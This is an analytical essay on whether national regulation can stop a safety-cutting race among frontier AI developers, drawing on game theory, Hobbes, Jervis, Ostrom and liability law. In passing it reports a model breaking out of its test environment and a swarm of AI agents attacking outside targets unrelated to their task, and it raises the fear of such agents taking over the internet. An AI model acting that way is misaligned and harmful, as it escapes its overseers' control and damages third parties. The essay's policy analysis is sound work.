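# Can national regulation end a race among AI companies when states cannot end their own?

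## What is the race, and what would end it?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, as companies in most young industries do. This competition becomes a race when each developer gives up safety or caution for speed because it expects its rivals to do so.

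Safety work slows AI developers down because it draws on the same resources as building new models. Developers need compute, meaning chips and data-centre capacity, to train and run their models, and testing one model uses compute that could help train the next. A researcher who spends a month finding out why a model broke out of its test environment loses a month of work on a better model. Testing also delays release, and a rival may be selling its own model in the meantime.

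In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, explained how commercial competition can lead AI companies to cut safety work. Coming first can bring lasting advantages, such as customers who find it hard to switch and an early claim on scarce talent and hardware. A company that cuts safety work to go faster therefore improves its own expected place and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. They did not think this was inevitable. When latecomers can learn from the leader's research and overtake it, speed is worth less. Drug makers also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most likely reason was that regulation, lawsuits and customers make drug makers pay for more of the harm they cause. AI developers pay for less of theirs, because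 buyers can hardly judge how safe a model is and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything.

States have faced a similar problem for much longer. In the study of international relations, anarchy means the absence of a sovereign, an authority that can make rules for all parties in a territory and enforce them, by force if necessary. Two states that have been at peace for a century still live in anarchy in this sense. The result is often a security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes others less secure, so they respond in kind. A state may build missiles only to deter an attack, but its neighbour has to guess the motive. Companies, unlike states, have governments above them, which is the remedy Thomas Hobbes proposed for individuals in the seventeenth century.

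### Two games that look alike

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to restrain themselves or to race. The numbers below are invented and stand for how good each outcome is for each company, all things considered.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: −1, B: 11 |
| **A races** | A: 11, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 11 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and end with 0 when they could have had 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. Even if B promises to hold back and A fully believes it, A still does better by racing. Something has to change these payoffs, and a penalty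 for racing is the obvious candidate.

Suppose the payoff for racing alone falls from 11 to 9, perhaps because the lone racer runs a greater risk of a disaster that would hurt it too. A now prefers to restrain if B restrains, by 10 to 9, but still prefers to race if B races. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, in which each party prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will also hold back. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable once the parties reach them.

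Let p be the probability that B restrains. In the assurance game, restraint then brings A 10p − (1 − p) on average and racing brings 9p, so restraint is the better choice when p is above one half. If the lone racer got only 5, p would only have to exceed one sixth. In the original table, no value of p is high enough, because racing is always better by exactly 1. A credible promise from B can therefore be enough to make restraint A's better choice in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Making a promise credible is hard and usually requires verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to a limit.

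Askell and colleagues listed five factors that help AI companies cooperate, and they fit the table fairly well. Trust is p. The shared gain from cooperating is 10, and the shared loss from racing is the gap between 10 and 0. A company's exposure if it cooperates alone is −1. The advantage it could take of a cooperative rival is either 11 or 9, and the kind of game depends on which number is right.

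### Which game are the developers playing?

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what a developer would do if it were sure that its rivals were holding back. The race is usually called one, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that any developer or country that slows down alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. That risk doesn't settle the question, because whoever holds back alone gets −1 in both games.

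*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a small model of the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Let W be the gain from winning, D the size of the loss if the winner loses control of its AI, and q the chance of that happening. If neither side builds, both get 0. Racing against a rival that holds back is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is more than 0 only if q is below W/(W + D). Below that threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it an assurance game, in which each side does better to hold back if the other does. For someone who thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, have both put the risk at 10% or more. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because it matters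 only when the rival is racing, and then racing is the better reply in both games.

The model is sound within its limits, but what companies do depends heavily on how large D seems to the people running them. Extinction would kill shareholders along with everyone else, but a lesser disaster, such as a swarm of AI agents that wrecks a large part of the internet, would mostly harm other people. A company that expected to bear a third of the loss in the example would treat the game as a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reached 25%. W may also be larger than the essay assumes. One commenter pointed out that fast progress could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age.

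Some developers may not want joint restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players each get 2 in a round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 if both choose the safe one. Game theorists call a game like this Deadlock, and neither player has a reason to regret mutual racing in it. Accumulated risk can change that. Two players who are always safe can each expect a total of 59, while two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by the chance that the risk never materialises. On those figures, racing is worse for both once the risk passes about 13%. A developer that puts the risk lower than that would sincerely oppose a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competing developer at once.

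The same dispute exists about states. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race between states to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, because such a race would be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The answer may also depend on what the parties are restraining. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios, classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That distinction seems plausible for companies, since a developer gives up little by testing thoroughly when everyone else does, but could gain a lot by being the only one to build a much stronger model.

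According to Lawfare, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This points towards an assurance game, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to make the same announcement. If a rival believed it and held back, the developer would get 11 instead of 0.

It is also unclear whether companies may lawfully give each other the assurance they need. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within AI developers that working with competitors would bring antitrust scrutiny. A government therefore has a role in either game. In a prisoner's dilemma it would have to change the payoffs, while in an assurance game it might only have to let companies make an agreement and help verify that they keep it.

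### Three things that "ending the race" can mean

A safety floor is a minimum standard of testing, security or disclosure that does not limit how fast companies develop AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set such floors. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes them as centring on duties such as publishing the internal document that sets out what a company's models may and may not do. A developer can publish that document and begin its largest training run the next day. The sponsors of the strongest state laws evidently believe the race continues, since New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) opens by describing labs racing to create ever more powerful systems.

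A pace rule limits how soon or how fast companies may develop more capable systems. For example, a law could let the compute in a company's largest training run grow by no more than half each year, and require nothing else. Every company could obey it without running any safety tests. They would also still compete on price and for customers and staff, and probably over who could get the most out of the permitted compute.

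Ending the rivalry itself would take something more drastic, such as a law that merged the developers into one national project. The merged project could still be careless and fast, especially if its leaders thought they were racing a foreign one.

In practice the three overlap a little. A demanding floor also slows things down, because a test that takes three months delays a release by three months. Still, most of the argument about regulation concerns the first two, and few people who want limits want the rivalry to end. Askell and colleagues explicitly said that companies can cooperate on safety while they compete on research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that separates the floor (risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) from the pace rule (speed limits on AI that improves itself and pacing of the frontier as a whole).

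A floor stops developers from giving up safety for speed below a set minimum, but they can still make that trade above it. A pace rule reduces what they can gain from the trade. A floor may satisfy someone who fears sloppy testing, but someone who fears that capabilities will advance faster than anyone's understanding of them, however good the tests, will want a pace rule.

### What people in the industry ask for

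In late July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A blog post by thezvi from the following day, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints it in full and counts 1,224 signatures; *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a later version with 1,386. The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

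The signatories include Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Meta's chief scientist, but they are a small part of the workforce. A tally quoted by thezvi, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts them at 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind lab. Signing did not take much courage at Anthropic or OpenAI, since both companies endorsed the letter. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his company had helped to shape its wording. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the letter played down the danger. The letter does show that many senior people at rival companies want the option of a common limit and do not think they can create it by themselves, but it does not show whether they would accept any particular limit.

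In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly, though not stop. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that, in the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets unrelated to its task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, for which they will need government support. Third, democratic governments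 try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Altman and Musk both said they agreed. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports a blunter reply from the former czar, David Sacks, who said the companies should slow down without asking for anything in return. He preferred product liability to a system of official approvals. Sacks has a point, because single companies do restrain themselves despite the −1 in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents with their models, though Fortune (2026) noted that both were also said to be working on more powerful ones. A leading company can evidently bear a short pause, but it might not be able to bear one that lasts a year.

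The media scholar Dave Karpf doubted the plan in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He remarked that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, and that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, have an effect only because serious government penalties back them.

A national government can impose such penalties, but there are three reasons to doubt that it can use them to end the race among the companies under its rule, in any of the three senses. First, the companies know more about the technology than any official and have a great deal of money at stake, so they may end up writing the rules meant to bind them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself for much the same reason. Second, the companies may leave, since Askell and colleagues thought that AI companies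 could generally relocate easily. Third, a law made in Washington does not bind a developer in China, and many American companies and policymakers fear they would cede the frontier to China if they slowed down alone.

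## Why is Hobbes's remedy open to companies but not to states?

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 as the English civil wars were ending, Hobbes asked how people would live without a government. He argued that even sensible people who mainly wanted to stay alive would end up fighting each other until somebody had enough power to stop them all. He did not assume that most people are wicked.

### From rough equality to war

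Hobbes begins Chapter 13 by claiming that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger, so nobody is strong enough to be safe. This equality also means that when two people want something they cannot both have, each thinks he has a fair chance of getting it, and they become enemies.

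Someone who plants a field must therefore expect others to join forces and take it, and perhaps his life, and whoever takes it then faces the same danger from the next group. Waiting is dangerous, so it is reasonable to strike first and master, by force or trickery, anyone who could become a threat. Hobbes called this anticipation and thought that self-preservation justified it. A few people who enjoy conquest are enough to start the process, because others who would gladly live within modest bounds could not survive long on defence alone, so they must expand too.

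Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition makes people attack for gain, distrust (which he called "diffidence") for safety, and glory over slights to their reputation. By war he meant a lasting tendency to fight, even when no one is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days. People in this condition do not farm, build or trade, because they cannot count on keeping what they make, and their life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". He reminded readers who doubted this that they locked their doors at night, and their chests even when they were at home, despite living in a country with laws and armed officers.

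Hobbes's three causes of conflict are all present among frontier developers, who want revenue, fear what a less careful rival might do, and want to be remembered for getting there first. Several are also close enough in capability for each to hope to win. But they already live under laws, and none of them can destroy a competitor's data centre. For a developer, striking first means releasing a model sooner or buying more chips. Hobbes's state of war survives among companies only where no law applies, and for most of AI's history no law set how much testing a model needed before its release.

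### Why a promise is not enough

The obvious way out of a race is an agreement. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes made it a rule of reason that a person should give up his right to do whatever he likes if others are willing to do the same. If they are not, he has no reason to, because he would only "expose himself to prey". Anthropic has stated a similar condition, saying it expects it would pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so.

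Hobbes then considered agreements in which one party has to act before the other. He argued that without a power to compel the second party, the first cannot be sure of getting anything in return, and so betrays himself to an enemy by acting first. Suppose two developers agree that each will suspend training for six months, A from January and B from July. By July, A has lost half a year, and B can keep the advantage by refusing to pause. A can foresee this in December, so it never pauses. If they pause at the same time, A risks less, but it still has to trust that B is not training a model in secret.

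The same agreement can work under a government. If A and B sign a contract and B breaks it, a court can make B pay more than it gained, so A can safely go first. Hobbes thought people keep their word because they fear the consequences of breaking it, since "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word".

Chapter 17 contains the best-known version of this thought, that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Hobbes considered several lesser substitutes for a permanent power and rejected each. A small group that bands together is not secure, because a slight addition of strength to the other side can decide the contest. A large crowd is no safer if each member follows his own judgement. People who unite for a single battle fall out once they have won, or once they no longer agree on who the enemy is. Similarly, rival AI developers could well hold back together for a few weeks after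 a frightening incident, but their interests would still differ when the fear wore off.

Hobbes also asked why people cannot live together with nobody in command, as bees and ants do. Part of his answer was that among bees the private good and the common good are the same, whereas people compare themselves with each other and want to come out ahead.

Hobbes's remedy is for everyone to hand over the right of governing himself to one person or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. That person or assembly, the sovereign, then has the combined strength of all its subjects and can frighten each into keeping the peace. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company gained 1 by racing, whatever its rival did, so a sovereign that reliably took away more than 1 from any company that raced would make restraint the better choice.

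### Gladiators and firms

Hobbes knew that his remedy did not extend to relations between states. He wrote that even if individuals had never lived in a war of all against all, kings have always stood in the "state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns along their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. He did not propose a ruler over kings, because he thought that kings who guard their frontiers in this way protect their subjects' work, so the misery of lone individuals does not follow. A farmer can bring in his harvest while two kings threaten each other, but he could not if he had to guard the field himself.

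In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave a related reason, that states are harder to destroy than people. He quoted Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared that war would ruin England: "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do, so its neighbours have less to fear from it. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

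Both reasons hold only if the contest leaves most subjects unharmed. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten subjects as much as their rulers, wherever it was built. If the risk is as large as Amodei and Musk have said, the lack of a remedy among states is much less tolerable than Hobbes supposed.

Jervis also explained why the lack of a sovereign traps even states that do not want to conquer anyone. He started from the stag hunt, the assurance game of the previous section, in which any hunter who doubts the others may leave his post to chase a rabbit. States are worse placed than the hunters for three reasons. First, leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that is content today may not be content in ten years. Second, states try to control land and supplies abroad because no authority guarantees their access to them, which is part of the reason Japan pushed into China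 and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. Third, states face the security dilemma, in which the means one state uses to protect itself threaten others. A householder can bar his windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but Britain could not protect its shipping without a navy that also threatened German trade and colonies.

Jervis found an example in a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would roughly cancel out and the money would still be spent. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote the memorandum, concluded that building was, on balance, to Britain's advantage. Jervis noted that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.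 Nicholson may have left it out because nobody could guarantee that outcome.

The state helps companies with each of these problems. A contract still binds a company after its chief executive leaves. Courts protect its claim to the chips it has paid for, so it doesn't need to occupy the factory that makes them. It can defend itself against theft and sabotage by calling the police, which does not frighten its competitors.

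Scholars of international relations have long compared states with companies, usually to understand states. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), borrowed the idea of a market from economics. A market arises without design from the dealings of firms that each look after themselves. Once it exists, firms that ignore its pressures tend to fail, whatever their intentions. Waltz thought that states create the international system in much the same way and then cannot escape it.

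Waltz also acknowledged that firms differ from states. Firms look after their own interests only within limits set by governments, such as food and drug standards, antitrust law and laws against shooting a competitor. In international politics, almost anything is allowed. Firms also fail far more often than states. Waltz wondered which of a list of states and large companies would still exist in a hundred years, and said he would bet on the states, perhaps even on Uganda.

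Describing AI companies as states in an arms race reverses Waltz's comparison of states to firms, and can easily leave out his important qualification that governments limit how firms compete. Still, most of the limits he listed are minimum safety standards or rules of fair play, and firms compete fiercely within them, so the existence of a government does not by itself end a race.

### The argument in premises

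The disanalogy between companies and states can be put as follows.

1. A race persists because nobody can guarantee to each party that the others will hold back.
2. Companies have a common superior that can give this guarantee.
3. States have no common superior.
4. Therefore Hobbes's remedy is open to companies but not to states.

Premise 1 covers only distrust, one of Hobbes's three causes of quarrel. Removing distrust is enough to end a race in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis observed that each player in a prisoner's dilemma would give up its own power to defect if the others lost theirs too. Such players need somebody who can hold all of them to restraint, including the one that asked for the guarantee. In Deadlock, the companies prefer racing together to holding back together, so none of them will ask, and a government would have to impose restraint for the sake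 of everyone else. Hobbes's sovereign can do all of this, since people who fear punishment will hold back whether their motive was gain, distrust or pride. The premise should therefore be "nobody can hold all the parties to restraint".

Even in this form, the claim is a little too strong. As Jervis also noted, a prisoner's dilemma that the players expect to repeat indefinitely becomes more like a stag hunt, because a player that defects today may lose the others' cooperation tomorrow. Rivals can therefore sometimes restrain each other without a sovereign. This works badly if one round may settle the contest. A developer that expects the first company to automate AI research to stay ahead for good has little reason to worry about how its rivals will treat it afterwards. So how much the companies need a government depends partly on how permanent they think a victory would be.

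Premise 2 is true of companies in the same country. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all answer to the US government. A Chinese developer answers to the Chinese government, and its relation to the American companies is closer to anarchy than to common government. The guarantee also covers only what a government can observe, and how accurate a regulator has to be is a separate problem. The American companies' current position is also somewhat absurd, because the government that could make an agreement between them binding might prosecute them under antitrust law for making it.

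Premise 3 is hard to dispute for the states that matter most. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions and authorise force, somewhat as a sovereign could, but the United States and China are permanent members, and each can veto any such measure against itself.

The lack of a common sovereign does not by itself rule out Hobbes's remedy for states, because the individuals he described had no sovereign either until they created one. Hobbes thought a sovereign could be created by agreement, when people submit to a ruler in the hope of protection, or by force, as when a conqueror spares his enemies on condition that they obey.

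States could in principle create a common sovereign by agreement or by force. An agreement would require every great power to hand over its means of defence at about the same time, and any that went first would have no assurance that the others would follow. If they used force instead, some state would have to fight the war that the remedy is meant to prevent. States also have less reason than individuals to submit to a sovereign, as long as their subjects can live tolerably without a world government.

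Companies already live under governments that could apply Hobbes's remedy, while states would have to create a power above themselves in the same conditions that make it hard for them to agree. This is a big advantage for AI companies, which do not have to establish a common authority before one can restrain them.

### Authority comes in degrees

The political scientist Helen Milner (1991), in *The Assumption of Anarchy in International Relations Theory*, questioned whether domestic and international politics are so different. If anarchy means the lack of a government, she noted, the contrast depends on how scholars define government, for instance as a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Milner thought a sharp line was difficult to maintain in practice because both realms have degrees of hierarchy. For example, some governments cannot collect taxes in their own provinces, while members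 of the European Union routinely obey a court that sits above them.

Waltz admitted, as Milner reported in a footnote, that anarchy and hierarchy are ideal types, but he treated them as a dichotomy because this made for a simpler theory. That may be a good enough reason for a theorist who wants to explain why wars recur, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether a particular government can stop a particular company.

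The better reply is that a difference of degree can be very large. The American government can search a developer's offices, fine it, and order it to switch off a cluster of chips. No body can do these things to the American government. Premises 2 and 3 still hold if they claim only that companies have much more authority above them than states do.

Milner complained that the usual picture leads scholars to treat all states as if they were the same. It would be just as mistaken to treat all governments as equally sovereign over an AI company. The country that contains the company's headquarters, its staff and most of its data centres has a far stronger hold on it than a country where it only sells subscriptions. Milner also wanted scholars to pay more attention to interdependence, meaning that one party's ability to get what it wants depends on what the other chooses to do. Governments and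 companies can be interdependent too. A government whose army and tax office run on a company's models may hesitate to shut that company down, even if nobody doubts its legal right to do so.

### A government that can act may choose not to

AI companies have been racing under governments that had the power to stop them the whole time. This shows that a government able to stop a race won't necessarily want to.

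Hobbes thought the sovereign's own interests would take care of this. In a later chapter of *Leviathan*, he argued that a monarch's private interest coincides with the public's, since no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor or weak. The argument has some force, because a government would suffer from an AI catastrophe along with everyone else. But its interest in strong subjects may also lead it to want faster AI development, especially if it is watching a rival state. Officials may also listen too closely to the companies. Jervis remarked that cooperation is especially hard when a military-industrial complex presses a state to value arms for their own sake, and an influential AI industry could have a similar effect.

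All this is a good reason not to expect too much, but it does not refute the argument, which is about what is possible. Even if the United States and China both sincerely wanted to stop racing, nobody could hold them to it. If Congress does nothing about a race among American companies, however, voters can elect a different Congress, which will have the power it needs. Having that power helps only if the government uses it.

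### A company can lose only what it has

Hobbes's subjects feared for their lives, whereas a company mostly stands to lose money, and only as much as it has. Its shareholders can normally lose no more than they paid for their shares. Economists call someone judgment-proof if he cannot pay for all the harm he causes, and an AI company might cause far more harm than it could pay for.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $400 billion is considering a shortcut that would bring it $20 billion but add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, which is five times the gain. A law that made the company pay for all the damage would not prevent the shortcut, because the company can lose at most the $400 billion it is worth. Its expected loss is 1% of that, or $4 billion, which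 is less than the $20 billion it would gain, so it takes the shortcut.

More generally, let G be the company's gain, r the added risk of disaster, H the harm and K the company's assets. Society as a whole is better off without the shortcut if rH is greater than G. But when K is smaller than H, liability deters the company only if rK is greater than G. In the example, liability does not deter harmful shortcuts worth between $4 billion and $100 billion to the company. This is a serious limit on the product liability that David Sacks preferred to official approvals. Compulsory insurance would put more money at stake, but insurers can also go bankrupt, and it is hard to imagine one that could pay out $10 trillion.

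A government can avoid much of the problem by punishing the shortcut rather than the disaster. If it fines the company $30 billion for skipping a required test, whether or not anything goes wrong, the company can afford to pay but would rather run the test. The fine only has to exceed what the company gains from the shortcut, which is usually much less than the harm to the world.

The fine can still fail to deter a desperate company. A start-up with $5 billion in assets might have a one in ten chance of making $200 billion from the same shortcut, an average gain of $20 billion. If it succeeds, it can pay the $30 billion fine. If it fails, it can pay only $5 billion before it goes bankrupt. The fine therefore costs it $7.5 billion on average, which is less than the average gain, so the gamble is still attractive.

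Fines are the wrong tool against a company like that. The government would need to stop the training run before it finished, by ordering the company to halt, cutting off its access to chips or prosecuting its executives. None of these measures depends on how much money the company has. The sword in Hobbes's phrase includes them as well as fines, so a sovereign still has power over a company that would go bankrupt before it could pay a large enough fine. But the government has to act early, on evidence of risk, because after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left who can pay for the damage.

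### Who restrains the sovereign?

John Locke, writing a generation after Hobbes, thought this remedy could leave people in more danger than before. He wrote that people who submit to an absolute ruler because they fear each other are like people who protect themselves from polecats and foxes but feel safe being eaten by lions. Subjects have no judge to turn to in a dispute with such a ruler, so they are still in the state of nature with him, and he is much stronger than any neighbour was.

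Much the same worry applies to AI. A government that decides who may train the most powerful models could use that power to reward its friends and ruin its critics, or keep the best system for itself. Someone who thinks this is more dangerous than a race among several companies has a coherent reason to reject Hobbes's remedy even where it is available.

Locke wanted a government in which an assembly made the laws and its members had to obey them. An AI regulator could work within similar limits, with powers defined by a legislature and a right of appeal to the courts. It needs authority over the companies to restrain them, but it does not need authority over everyone else. Hobbes would have distrusted any such division of power. The right of appeal that protects companies from unjust orders can also delay a justified order to stop a training run, and the company may finish training the model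 before the judges rule.

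## When do penalties stop a race?

The payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma (10, 11, −1 and 0) come from *Governing the commons*, by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990). In her example, two herders share a meadow, and each must decide whether to limit their herd or overgraze. Many writers had concluded from examples like this that only a strong government could save a shared resource. Ostrom added a government to the example and showed that it could leave the herders worse off if it punished the wrong herder too often.

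Suppose the herders are replaced by two AI developers, A and B, and a regulator that never makes a mistake fines any company that races 2. If B holds back, A gets 11 − 2 = 9 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets −2 by racing and −1 by holding back. A therefore does better by holding back whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both hold back, earn 10 and pay no fine.

Real regulators make mistakes. Let y be the probability that the regulator punishes a company that races, and x the probability that it wrongly punishes one that holds back. If B restrains, A can expect 10 − 2x from restraint and 11 − 2y from racing. If B races, A can expect −1 − 2x from restraint and −2y from racing. Either way, racing brings A 1 more before fines and costs it 2(y − x) more in fines. For any penalty F and any gain from racing G, restraint is the better choice when

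F(y − x) > G.

If y equals x, a company can expect the same fine however it behaves, and no penalty is large enough to deter it.

Suppose the regulator is right with the same probability, a, about both kinds of company. Then y is a and x is 1 − a, so the condition becomes F(2a − 1) > G. With a penalty of 2 and a gain of 1, the regulator has to be right more than 75% of the time. *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of Ostrom's book, works through an example in which the regulator is right only 70% of the time. A's average payoffs are then as follows.

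| | No regulator | Always right | Right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both restrain** | 10 | 10 | 9.4 |
| **Only A races** | 11 | 9 | 9.6 |
| **Only B races** | −1 | −1 | −1.6 |
| **Both race** | 0 | −2 | −1.4 |

At 70%, racing is better for A by 0.2 whatever B does. Both companies therefore race and end with −1.4 each, compared with 0 without a regulator. The fines go to the treasury, so they are not a loss to everyone, but the race continues and the public also has to pay for the regulator.

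A larger penalty can make up for poor accuracy. At 70% accuracy, y − x is 0.4, so any penalty above 2.5 restores restraint. With a penalty of 3, for example, A gets 9.1 if it holds back along with B and 8.9 if it races alone. But when both hold back, each is still fined three times in ten despite having done nothing wrong. At 55% accuracy, the penalty would have to exceed 10, which is everything the companies gain from joint restraint.

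Missing a racer and fining a careful company weaken deterrence equally. A regulator that catches 60% of racers and never fines a careful company deters racing exactly as well as one that catches 90% of racers and fines 30% of careful companies. Companies would much prefer the first regulator, and a legislature that wants their cooperation probably should too.

In an assurance game, even an error-prone regulator can be good enough. In the earlier example, where racing alone brought 9, A held back only if it thought B was more than 50% likely to hold back. The regulator with 70% accuracy and a fine of 2 lowers that threshold to 10%, although it fails in the prisoner's dilemma. How good a regulator has to be therefore depends on whether developers race mainly because they distrust each other or because they want to win even if their rival holds back.

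### Judging an AI developer

In the AI case, y is the chance that the regulator punishes a developer that cuts its safety work, and x is the chance that it punishes a developer that did the work properly. Safety effort is much harder to measure than the number of cattle on a meadow. A developer can run every test on a list without looking hard for the behaviour it hopes not to find. A careful developer can also release a model that misbehaves in a way nobody foresaw.

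Accidents are weak evidence of effort, although punishing them would be the simplest approach. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless developer has a 5% chance of a serious incident in a year and a careful one has a 1% chance. Then y − x is only 0.04, and the penalty must exceed 25 times the gain from racing. If a company gained $20 billion by cutting corners, the fine would have to be above $500 billion, which may be more than the company is worth. Evaluators inside the company could inspect the work itself, which should distinguish careful companies from careless ones better than waiting for accidents.

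Secrecy lowers y too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms whose progress stays hidden for a fixed time until they deploy it. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it harder for the two to sustain restraint. A regulator that learned about new models only when they were released would have a similar problem, because y would be close to zero during the months of training.

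The gain from racing may also differ between companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who fell behind tended to turn to unsafe choices, although this finding came from an exploratory analysis. If companies behave the same way, a fine that restrains the leader may be too small to restrain the company in third place. The experiment did not include monitoring or liability, so it does not show that penalties would have helped.

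### Punishment that comes too late

An existential catastrophe would leave few people, if any, to hold to account. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem. In the formula, y is close to zero for the worst outcomes, so the size of F hardly matters.

Smaller disasters raise the difficulty described earlier, that a company can lose only what it has. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) accepts this and proposes an explicit cap on developers' liability, partly so that insurers will cover it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a scheme for approving frontier models, questions whether liability will make companies guard against many of the harms from AI, because those harms are too unpredictable for companies to take into account.

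Trout would make developers buy insurance from the government before anything goes wrong. The price would rise with the risk they create, so they could save money at once by making their models safer. That price is hard to set. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, who have an obvious reason to give low estimates, and would use a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. It is hard to know how well this would work for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

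Requiring approval in advance goes further, because the company may not train or release a model until the regulator agrees. This moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) borrows an argument from Judge Weeramantry, who dissented in 1995 when New Zealand tried to continue its case against French nuclear tests at the International Court of Justice. He thought that when damage may be irreversible, the burden of proof should fall on whoever creates the threat, since that party has most of the information. AI developers are in much the same position. If the regulator has to prove a violation, its lack of information protects the company. Under advance approval, that lack of information delays the release instead, so the company has a reason to explain what it knows.

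Refusal also takes time from a company instead of money, so it works against a start-up that could never pay a large fine. The more a six-month lead is worth, the more a company loses by waiting six months, whereas a fine that a legislature set years ago stays the same.

A regulator that approves models must still judge developers accurately. If refusal costs a company d, the condition for restraint is d(y − x) > G, as it was for fines. A regulator that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones will delay both, and the public will wait longer for useful models. Approval before release also does not prevent harm from a model that its developer is still testing or using internally. To prevent that, the regulator would have to decide before training, when there is no finished model to examine.

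### Why would the regulator bother?

So far, y has been fixed, but somebody has to do the inspecting. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three groups whose members copy whoever in their own group is doing best. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement. A regulator receives funding whenever a user adopts the system, whether or not it has enforced anything.

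In this model, enforcement costs a regulator money and brings it nothing, so regulators stop enforcing and developers stop complying, no matter how severe the punishment is on paper. Alalawi and colleagues then added a reward for catching unsafe developers, which helped but sometimes produced a cycle. Regulators enforced the rules and developers complied, but soon there was nobody left to catch, so regulators stopped enforcing. Unsafe development then returned.

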